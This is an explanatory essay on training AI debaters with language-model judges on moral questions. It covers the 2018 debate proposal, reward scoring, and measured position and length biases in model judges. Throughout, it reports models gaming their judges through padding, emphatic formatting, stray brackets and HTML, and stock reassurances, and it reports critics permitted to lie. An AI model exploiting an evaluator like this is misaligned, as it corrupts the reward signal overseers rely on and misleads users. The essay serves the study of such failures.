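# Language-model judges in place of human moral verdicts when training AI debaters

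## How a model judge's verdict trains a debater

In AI safety research, debate is a way of training language models. Two models argue about a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training makes the models more likely to produce arguments like the winning one. Researchers devised debate for questions that a person can't answer unaided. They reasoned that the person may still be able to tell which of two arguments survives criticism. The original proposal used a human judge, but recent training runs have usually used another language model. This change matters a good deal on ethical questions, because nobody has an answer key to check the verdict against.

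### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A person reads everything and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" centrally claims that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater that gets good enough at winning should end up telling the truth, because a false statement gives the opponent an easy target. In the paper's example, two debaters recommend a holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited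 passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objection to its end, rather than weigh everything about both places. The paper supports this intuition with a theorem that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger than what such a judge could check alone. The theorem assumes that this limited judge never makes a mistake, which the paper lists among the gaps in its theory.

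Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, though people often mistake it for a way to get better answers from a trained chatbot. Once training ends, a user can stop the game as soon as the debaters have stated their answers, because arguing during training has already shaped the model that produces them.

Because human time is expensive, *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) proposed training a separate model to predict the verdict a person would give and letting it judge most of the debates. The paper suggested that this predictor could be weaker than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating, and proposed showing the same debate to the predictor and a person to measure how closely they agree. Irving repeated the plan in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), and added a worry he called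 unresolved. If the judge has to reach human level before anyone can train debaters on it, then somebody must first solve the alignment problem for the judge.

Even the one experiment reported in "AI safety via debate" used a machine as judge. An image classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by two debaters, one honest and one lying. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. The researchers trained it beforehand and did not update it during the debaters' training, because training them together would have assumed access to the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

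The paper makes only cautious claims about values. It acknowledges that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog and still doubt it on "complex moral questions", and it asks whether argument would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. It also raises belief bias as a concern, meaning the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The paper offers no evidence on moral debate, but it calls for experiments with biased human judges.

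### One training step

Suppose two AI debaters argue over whether I should report a friend who told his insurer that his phone was stolen when he had actually lost it. Debater A says I should, because the insurer passes the cost on to other customers and keeping quiet makes me a party to the lie. Debater B says I shouldn't, because the sum is small, a fraud record could lose him his job, and I could instead press him in private to pay the money back. A model judge reads both arguments and names a winner.

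The scoring can follow the method that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use for debaters that solve mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper. They run the judge eight times on each debate, and the verdicts can differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. If six verdicts go to A, A's reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and B's is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

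Next comes the change to the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A reward of 0.75 means little until one knows what other arguments would have earned, so the procedure samples several versions of A's argument and scores each of them. One common rule, which De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, applied to moral arguments, subtracts from each version's reward the average reward of the others:

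advantage of version *i* = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (*G* − 1)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of version *i* and *G* is the number of versions. If four versions earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the best has an advantage of about +0.33, the middle two have zero, and the worst has about −0.33. The update makes the wording of the best version more probable and that of the worst less probable, and leaves the other two about as probable as before. B's arguments go through the same process. In the set-up of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, A and B are a single model under two different prompts, so both sets of updates change the same weights. The judge's weights don't change, so researchers call it a *frozen judge*.

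This is an *outcome reward*, meaning it depends only on the verdict. The reward is 0.75 whether A won because of the point about other customers, because it sounded confident, or because the judge happened to read it first. Everything in the winning text gets credit, including any statistic the debater made up. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues add penalties for excess length and broken formatting, but none for a bad argument.

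The phone example gives the debaters opposite answers from the start. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead use a *proposer*, which offers an answer ("talk to him first, and report him if he won't repay"), and a *critic*, which attacks it. The critic receives a reward of 1 − *r* however good the answer is. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, team members Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. The deployed model gives only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters to them only through its effect on that answer.

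In *consultancy*, one model argues to the judge without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared it with debate, using language models as "stand-ins for human judges". According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023, and experiments with human and model judges have found that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is decent evidence for having an opponent. But the experimenters had to know which answer was wrong, and they could not run the same test on the case of the friend and his phone without first establishing that.

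### Why a model does the judging

AI feedback on ethical matters is older than debate training with language models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic using human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. For each harmful prompt, they took two responses and asked a model which was better under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle asked which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They trained a scoring model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and the human helpfulness data, then trained the assistant to score well.

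Bai and colleagues used a model partly to save human labor. At a minute per comparison, a person would need about 3,000 hours to produce that many labels, and would have to start again each time the objective changed. With a model, the researchers could rewrite a principle and rerun the labeling. Debate training needs even more labels, because each debate requires eight verdicts and every training step uses new debates.

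Brown-Cohen and Kenton give length as another reason to use model judges. A single attempt at a long computer task can run to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and nobody can read that fast enough to supply a training reward. They expect current AI systems to provide the reward for the next generation, so model judges, which were a stand-in for humans in 2024, are now what they plan to use. I doubt that the argument from length applies to moral debate, because two paragraphs about an insurance claim take only a minute to read. The reason to use a model there is the large number of verdicts needed.

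Today's judge also differs from the one Irving and colleagues wanted in 2018, which was a model fitted to human verdicts on debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with written instructions for judging. That is reasonable for mathematics, where they can compare its verdicts with the known answers. For moral questions, researchers now have to measure the agreement with people that the 2018 design would have trained for.

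In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's account, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results, and revise the protocol, but they don't decide who won a particular debate.

### What "the human verdict" can mean

An auditor needs something to compare the judge's verdicts with. For the friend's insurance claim, the only comparison available is "what people would say", which is ambiguous.

A human moral verdict might mean one reader's immediate answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell warn that such answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment and its biases.

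It might mean the distribution of answers in a population, for example 55 of 100 adults saying to report him and 45 saying not to, with a different split in another country.

Or it might mean the considered answer a person reaches after hearing both sides. Irving and Askell lean towards this. They distinguish asking "Do you prefer A or B?" from asking the same question in light of an argument. The ideal they describe, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is the answer someone would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge, and as long as they liked to think. Nobody can observe that answer, and a verdict after twenty minutes with two good arguments is a rough substitute. Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing even at the ideal, so considered answers will also vary from person to person.

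A judge can match one of these and miss another. Suppose that 55 people in 100 would report the friend when first asked, and that only 40 would after reading both debaters. A judge that votes for reporting eight times out of eight agrees with the typical first reaction. It also hides how divided people are, and it contradicts the considered majority. A judge that votes three to five against reporting comes close to the considered spread and looks poor beside the first reactions. (The six votes out of eight in the training step were one model's answers to the same prompt, so they were no estimate of what share of people would side with A.)

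The immediate answer is also a problematic training target because people give it before they hear any argument. A judge that reproduced it perfectly would return the same reward whatever the debaters wrote. Debaters can learn to argue only if their arguments can change the judge's verdict, but bad arguments may change it too.

There is some evidence that a judge can often agree with human ratings without being useful for training. The small judge that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested picked the argument that crowdworkers had rated higher in 78.5% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same when the order changed, yet training on its verdicts did not improve the model's moral judgment. Human verdicts also depend on the instructions. Bai and colleagues originally asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. When they told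 workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, the harmlessness scores of their models became closer, which they suspect was because of the new instruction.

### Judge hacking without an answer key

*Judge hacking* means getting more reward from the judge by exploiting its errors instead of arguing or answering better. Bai and colleagues saw an early case when they trained their assistant for too long. It began to answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", whatever the prompt was about. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, has flaws that a model will find if it is trained hard enough against that source.

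Researchers can detect a debater hacking the judge if they have an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues track the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true correctness of the answers, and they count a falling correlation as hacking. Without the key, researchers can't measure that correlation, and the reward rises whether the debater argues better or fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that a developer then can't tell when the hacking began or which version of the model to keep.

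On an ethical question, a model judge's "error" has to mean a departure from a specified human verdict, such as that of a particular panel of people who have read both arguments. If a debater were hacking the model judge, its win rate would rise more with that judge than with the human panel. Suppose its win rate against its untrained self rises from 50% to 80% with the model judge but only from 50% to 55% with the panel. Most of the gain with the model judge is then suspect, but the gap doesn't prove hacking, because the panel may have been tired or may have missed a good point that the model caught. Somebody would have to read the debates to find out.

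The judge's verdicts diverge from people's only where it has a *judge-specific bias*, one that sways the model but not people. In Google DeepMind's runs, the critics began using bold type, capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws, which would probably irritate human readers more than persuade them. A *shared bias* sways both the model and people. If B mentions, truthfully or not, that the friend's daughter has been ill, and the judge and the human panel both soften, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the bias. Replacing the model with people wouldn't help either. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, in that a judge who readily accepts statements that confirm an ethical bias may get even more biased debates.

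Irving suggested a partial way around this in the 2019 interview. In one experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and employers called back more often when the name sounded white. We can tell that the name shouldn't decide the outcome without knowing whom to hire. The same test works on the insurance debate if we change the friend's name, or print B's argument first, and check whether the verdict stays the same. This can reveal a bias even when every judge shares it, but only for features that people already agree are irrelevant, and they may well not agree about the daughter's illness.

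## What theory predicts when the judge is biased

How much harm a bias does depends on how far debaters learn to exploit it during training. A judge that slightly prefers longer arguments may do little damage while debaters write at their natural length. But training rewards debaters for whatever wins the judge's vote, and adding words is easy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models in training amplify the features that are easiest to manipulate, most often length.

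### A judge with one bias

The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the model judge picks side A. The log-odds of that verdict are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so zero means an even chance. Suppose that

log-odds that the judge picks A = *v* + *b* × *x*

Here *v* is how much more merit the judge sees in A's case than in B's, *x* is how much more of some surface feature A's text has than B's, and *b* is the weight the judge gives that feature. People reading the same debate have their own *v* and give the feature a smaller weight, *c*.

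In the argument over the friend's insurance claim, suppose the judge and the people find the two cases equally good apart from length, so *v* = 0, and A writes 300 words more than B. If *b* is 0.5 per 100 words, the log-odds that the judge picks A are 1.5, and A wins 82% of the time. If *c* is 0.1 per 100 words, the log-odds among people are 0.3, and A wins 57% of the time.

Suppose one of four equally good versions of A's argument is 300 words longer than B's and the other three are the same length as B's. The long one receives a reward of about 0.82 and the others 0.5. Under the update rule that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used, the long one has an advantage of +0.32 and each short one about −0.11, so the update makes long arguments more probable. This calculation doesn't include the human weight *c*, so training raises *x* whenever *b* is positive, even if people dislike the feature.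 With *c* = −0.2, A's share of human verdicts would drop to 35%, but its reward would still be 0.82.

Researchers have fitted equations of this shape to real verdicts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) modelled a GPT-4 judge's choices between chatbot answers, with separate terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. When they set the length difference to zero, the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and a ranking from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so separating out the effect of length seems to work, at least on average. Their length term flattens out for large differences, unlike the straight line above. The term *v* also isn't pure merit. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which fits a similar model to votes in a French chatbot arena, warns against treating whatever the presentation terms don't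 explain as skill.

The human weight may also be larger than 0.1. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters chose the better of two outputs 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% after the researchers reversed which one was longer. The raters seemed to respond more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

Even if *b* and *c* started out equal, which would make this a shared bias, they might not stay equal during training. The designers of AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected, originally did not adjust for length because people had shown similar biases on their data. Once developers competed on the benchmark, their systems could exploit its biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed.

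### Why contested questions are more exposed

Suppose B, and not A, has the 300 extra words. The table gives A's chance of winning as its advantage in merit grows.

| Merit in A's favour (*v*) | A wins, equal lengths | A wins, B 300 words longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |

The same padding lowers A's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when the cases are even and by 13 when A's case is much better. It reverses the likely verdict whenever A's advantage is below 1.5.

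The incentive to pad changes in the same way. If both sides have written the same amount, adding 100 words gains a debater about 12 points when *v* is 0 and about 2 points when that debater already leads by 3. A debater on the right side of a question with a clear answer therefore has little to gain from tricks, but on a contested question *v* may be close to zero however well both sides argue, and small advantages in presentation then decide the reward.

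This assumes that the judge is as undecided as people are. A model judge might hold a firm view on a question that divides people, with *v* = 3 in favour of reporting the friend. Padding would then matter less, but A would win about 95% of the time with almost any argument. Debaters would mostly learn from the reward which side the judge favours.

### What an opponent changes

If both debaters can add words equally easily, *x* returns to zero and length no longer affects the verdict. If they choose their own answers, they then have no reason to prefer one for the sake of length. But the added words remain, and the pressure to add more never eases, because with the verdict back at 50%, another 100 words would again gain either side 12 points. By contrast, a debater facing an opponent that never changed would gain less and less as its win rate approached 100%. The padding matters most when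 the deployed model produces the kind of text that training padded, such as a proposer's first answer.

Many features of a moral argument don't cancel out, because only one side can use them. B can mention the friend's sick daughter, while A has no equally moving fact in favour of reporting. If the judge overweights sympathy, training will favour merciful verdicts as well as sentimental prose. Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe a related imbalance in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* If a claim is true only when ten conditions all hold, its defender must establish all ten, while the opponent can avoid mentioning any of them.

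Turn order can also give one side an advantage. In Kovařík and Carey's model, when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their weights add up in log-odds, much as in the illustration, and order makes no difference to ideal debaters. Order matters when one argument changes the force of another. For example, a debater can raise an unlikely objection that takes a whole turn to answer, and a judge with limited patience may stop before hearing the answer. As a rough test, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order. If the debaters' rewards change substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

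To offset the advantage of speaking last, Irving and colleagues proposed letting both sides speak at once, running the debate in both orders, or giving one side a fixed bonus, as Go does for the player who moves second. In the illustration, the bonus is a constant added to the log-odds. It would work only while the advantage stayed the same size, and a debater can learn during training to gain more from speaking last.

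The proposer and critic have unequal roles by design. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the critic can tailor its attack to an answer it has already seen, while the proposer must write something that withstands any attack. Suppose the critic also has no length limit and writes 1,200 words more than the proposer, which lowers the proposer's log-odds by 6. Without the extra words, an answer with a merit of 1 would win 73% of the time and an answer with a merit of −1 would win 27%. With them, each wins less than 1% of the time. With eight votes per debate, both answers will nearly always score zero, and when they do, the proposer learns nothing about which was better.

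An opponent can also tell the judge about a trick. B might point out that A's last three paragraphs repeat its first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Suppose the judge discounts the padding by half once B complains. A's log-odds of winning fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and its win rate falls from 82% to 68%. If the judge ignores the complaint, B has wasted a turn, and training on an outcome reward will lead it to stop complaining and start padding. A judge that believes every complaint is no better, because debaters can then gain an advantage by falsely accusing their opponents of padding.

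### Reward overoptimisation

The illustration predicts a growing gap between the model judge and people, but not that the arguments get worse by human standards. As long as *c* is positive, people also move towards the longer text, only more slowly than the judge does. In actual training runs, pushing up an imperfect score often does eventually lower the thing the score was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward overoptimisation*.

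The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model (a model that scores text as a person might) stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the small ones while tracking the large one's score. That score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

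*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* measures how far the language model's output has moved from where it started (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The constant α sets the early gain and β how fast it erodes. The peak comes where log *d* = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before it did harm.

Some of the shortfall is ordinary noise. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also selects for lucky errors, so the real gain is smaller than the score suggests, but noise alone doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. In the illustration, *c* would turn negative as *x* grows while *b* stays the same.

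Later theory adds that, under fairly general conditions, the curve has at most one turning point, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold. The achievable gain also depends on the amount of human data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that it grows roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. This slow growth is discouraging for the 2018 plan of fitting a judge to human verdicts, but the result applies only loosely to an off-the-shelf judge, which was not fitted to such comparisons.

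A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, because a model can then earn a very high reward while being no more useful than before. The reward models they examined didn't appear to make such errors.

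Another precaution is to remove the known bias, for instance with a word limit. But a real judge has many biases, and training can exploit another one instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small Llama model. Its answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither problem occurred in runs without the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test texts can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. Finding out requires examining what the trained model writes. A judge of moral debate could therefore pass every test on arguments written before training and still fail on the debaters' later ones.

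### Whether any fixed judge can hold out

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will exploit any fixed source of reward, and this suspicion has some mathematical support. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising its average can never lower the average of the true reward. They show that when a model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, this condition practically never holds unless the two rewards rank all the mixtures identically or one of them is constant.

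Even if a judge ranks individual arguments as people do, training a debater on the judge's scores can lower its scores with people. Suppose the judge scores a poor argument 0, a padded one 0.9 and an excellent one 1, while people score them 0, 0.2 and 1, so both rank the three in the same order. A debater that writes excellent arguments half the time and poor ones otherwise averages 0.5 with both. If it switches to padding every time, its average rises to 0.9 with the judge and falls to 0.2 with people. A debater trained on the judge's scores therefore gains by switching if it can't reliably write excellent arguments.

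The theorem shows that such a switch exists, but not that training will find it. For a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable substitutes do exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) excludes when it restates the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a simplified score may rank the answers to a particular task perfectly, and warns that errors that are rare before training can become common afterwards.

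Experience so far supports the pessimistic predictions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model had the correct answer to each mathematics problem, but the model being trained still learned to fool it with stray brackets and HTML tags. Constraints on the training reduced this. A judge of moral arguments, which has no answer key, is unlikely to be harder to fool.

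The main reply is that debate changes the reward even though the judge stays fixed. The critic learns alongside the proposer, so a trick that works now may earn less reward once the critic has learned to expose it. This is a good reply for the proposer, but the critic is also training against the same frozen judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless designers restrict the players. Irving and colleagues expected debate to need other methods alongside it, and never claimed it would fix fragile models.

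Developers can also search for texts the judge overrates and train it to score them lower. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that this makes reward models harder to hack, whereas combining several reward models only slows the hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that language models trained with reward models hardened this way drift less and produce answers that another model judge prefers, though that judge may share the original's biases. Repeated retraining on fresh preferences also helps, but in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and retraining never eliminated the problem.

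All these repairs to the judge require someone to say which verdicts were wrong. That is easy enough when padding or stray brackets changed the verdict. But people disagree about whether the daughter's illness should count, and the two sides would retrain the judge in opposite directions.

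## Tests of position, length and self-preference bias in model judges

Nearly everyone agrees that an argument shouldn't win because the judge read it second, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. Researchers can therefore test for these biases without an answer key, although self-preference is harder to isolate than the other two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described all three in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Most later tests have also used chatbot answers, and few have used debates.

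### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an argument because of its place in the order. To test for it, researchers show the judge the same two arguments in both orders. If the judge picks A's case for reporting the friend when A comes first, and B's case when B comes first, the change in verdict is called a *presentation flip*.

Comparing a judge's graded verdicts on the same two texts in both orders separates its preference for content from its preference for position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2 (the first text is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let *q* be the judge's preference for A's content and *b* its preference for whichever text comes first. The verdict is *q* + *b* when A comes first and −*q* + *b* when A comes second, since a positive verdict always favours the first text. Half the difference between the two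 verdicts is *q*, and half their sum is *b*. A judge that answers +2 with A first and 0 with A second has *q* = 1 and *b* = 1, so it favours both A's argument and the first position. The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can mislead near the ends, where the judge can't give a more extreme verdict.

A model's verdicts vary partly at random, so some that flip when the order is swapped would also flip if the judge read the same prompt again. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, controlled for this by repeating identical prompts. One judge, Qwen 3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% on an identical repeat. If a judge picks A with probability *p* whatever the order, two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues,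 2026) points out that a flip rate above 50% therefore means that the order is affecting the verdicts.

Recent model judges often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested it on chatbot answers that contained advertising. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used essays in which school students argued for a position.

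| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 21% | Brocai and Becker |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27% | Brocai and Becker |
| Eight judges, average | 31% | *LLMAdBench* |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Four open-weight judges, pooled | 55% | Awuni and colleagues |
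| Llama 3 8B | 76% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the judge that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used to train debaters.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. In the cases where it chose the same position both times, that position was second in 794 and first in one. In Brocai and Becker's tests, the direction for GPT-5.4 mini depended on the material. When swapping the order changed its verdict, it had favoured the first text in 97% of cases when judging which of two school texts was easier to understand, but in only 3% when judging student essays. A fixed bonus for the disadvantaged side, like the one in Go, could therefore worsen the bias if a developer calculated it from different material.

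Position bias looks much smaller in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), where five judges compared pairs of identical answers and none favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the judges could call a tie, which is easy when the answers are identical. On pairs of different answers, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 32.8% once Soumik counted as a tie every verdict that flipped when the answers swapped places. The test with identical answers provides little evidence of how judges treat two different arguments that are about equally good.

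Most flips occur on closely matched pairs. GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict on 84% of the essay pairs that human raters had scored furthest apart, but on only 62% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs matter little, because a ranking built from many comparisons averages them out. That is a fair defence of using these judges to rank essays, but a weaker one for debate training on contested questions, where most comparisons are likely to be close and each verdict immediately becomes a reward.

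### Judging both orders

The usual correction for position bias is to have the judge read the debate twice, once with A first and once with B first. If the judge picks the same winner both times, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the developer scores the debate as a tie and gives each side half the reward.

This cancels the average advantage of a position, but it doesn't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. If A's case is better by 1 in log-odds, an unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time. If the judge also favours whichever argument comes first by 2 in log-odds, A wins 95% of the time when it is first and 27% when it is second. Under the tie rule, A's expected reward is 0.61, the average of those two win rates, so its lead over an even chance has halved, from 23 points to 11. A judge that always picked the first argument would give every debater 0.5 in every debate,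 and the rewards would provide no training signal. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* makes a similar criticism, that the rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them.

Soumik measured how the tie rule affected accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%, partly because the scoring counts a tie as an error whenever one answer is better. On ordinary chatbot answers, where human judges had also called some ties, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with those judges from 63.5% to 68.2%.

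A better prompt can make a judge's verdicts flip less often when the order is swapped. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason step by step and score five criteria before giving its verdict, its ties after swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Developers can also retrain the judge, or estimate the order effect and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) does the latter for several judges at once, then fits their corrected verdicts to a limited number of human comparisons.

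A judge can still show position bias when it scores each argument by itself. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a cosmetic reordering in rubric-based scoring changed the top-scoring candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### When the second speaker answers the first

Swapping the order of two arguments works only if each stands on its own. If B begins by answering A's point about the insurer's other customers, a transcript with B first makes no sense. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) swapped the order only when both debaters had written simultaneously, and otherwise alternated who opened. Over many debates, alternation evens out the advantage of position. But it can't show whether a particular verdict depended on the order, because B writes a different speech when it opens than when it replies.

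Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, measured how speaking order affects model judges of finished debates. They selected 1,300 transcripts from debate.org, where an audience had voted on the winner, so that each side spoke last equally often and won equally often from each position. On this sample, a judge with no order bias should pick Pro about equally often whether Pro speaks first or last. GPT-3.5 picked Pro in 61% of debates when Pro spoke last and 33% when Con did. For GPT-4, the figures were 55% and 45%.

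Liu and colleagues also found that the sides' labels affected GPT-4's verdicts. When they swapped only the letters A and B, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 40 debates, and in 36 of those it chose whichever side was called B. A careful swap test therefore has to swap the labels as well as the arguments.

GPT-4 did worse on parliamentary debates, in which four teams speak. According to *Debatrix* (2024), it always chose one of the two closing teams, usually the one that spoke last. The paper suggests that when the arguments are about equally strong, the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to rebut that speaker.

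These models are old, but debates on moral questions also show an advantage for the second speaker. It is unclear how much of that advantage is bias. In Liu and colleagues' data, before they balanced it, always naming the last speaker as the winner matched the audience's vote 67.5% of the time. The audience may have had the same bias as the models, or the Con side, which usually spoke last, may have argued better.

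### Verbosity bias

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to favour longer text regardless of what the extra length adds. To isolate it, Soumik used 50 answers, each paired with an expansion that was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
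| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

As a check, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They can therefore all recognize useful extra text, but three of them also prefer longer answers when the additions aren't useful.

People also favour longer answers, so only the part of a judge's length bias that exceeds theirs is specific to the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and ten of the judges favoured the longer response more often than the annotators did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked judges and people to rate how verbose a text was. The judges'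 ratings correlated with the text's length at 0.87 and the people's at only 0.44, so people seem better than the models at distinguishing verbosity from length.

Length bias can also make debate experiments hard to interpret. In early experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers couldn't tell whether a new prompt had improved the debates or only produced the longer arguments that the judge favoured.

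### Correcting for length

The crudest correction for length bias is a word limit, which some training runs impose on critics. A *length penalty* instead subtracts a fixed amount of reward per word. To calculate the *length-controlled win rate*, Dubois and colleagues fitted an equation to many verdicts, then set the difference in length to zero.

A length penalty or a length-controlled win rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how much length alone sways the judge. Suppose 100 words of filler add 0.5 to the judge's log-odds, but the longer arguments in the data usually also said more, so the fitted length term is 0.8 per 100 words. B now adds 100 words on how the friend could repay the insurer in instalments, a point worth 0.4 to an unbiased reader. The judge's log-odds rise by 0.9, the correction subtracts 0.8, and B gains only 0.1 for a point worth 0.4. This worry is realistic, since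 *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. That research compared texts of matched length instead, which avoids estimating the length term, though someone still has to produce texts of equal length.

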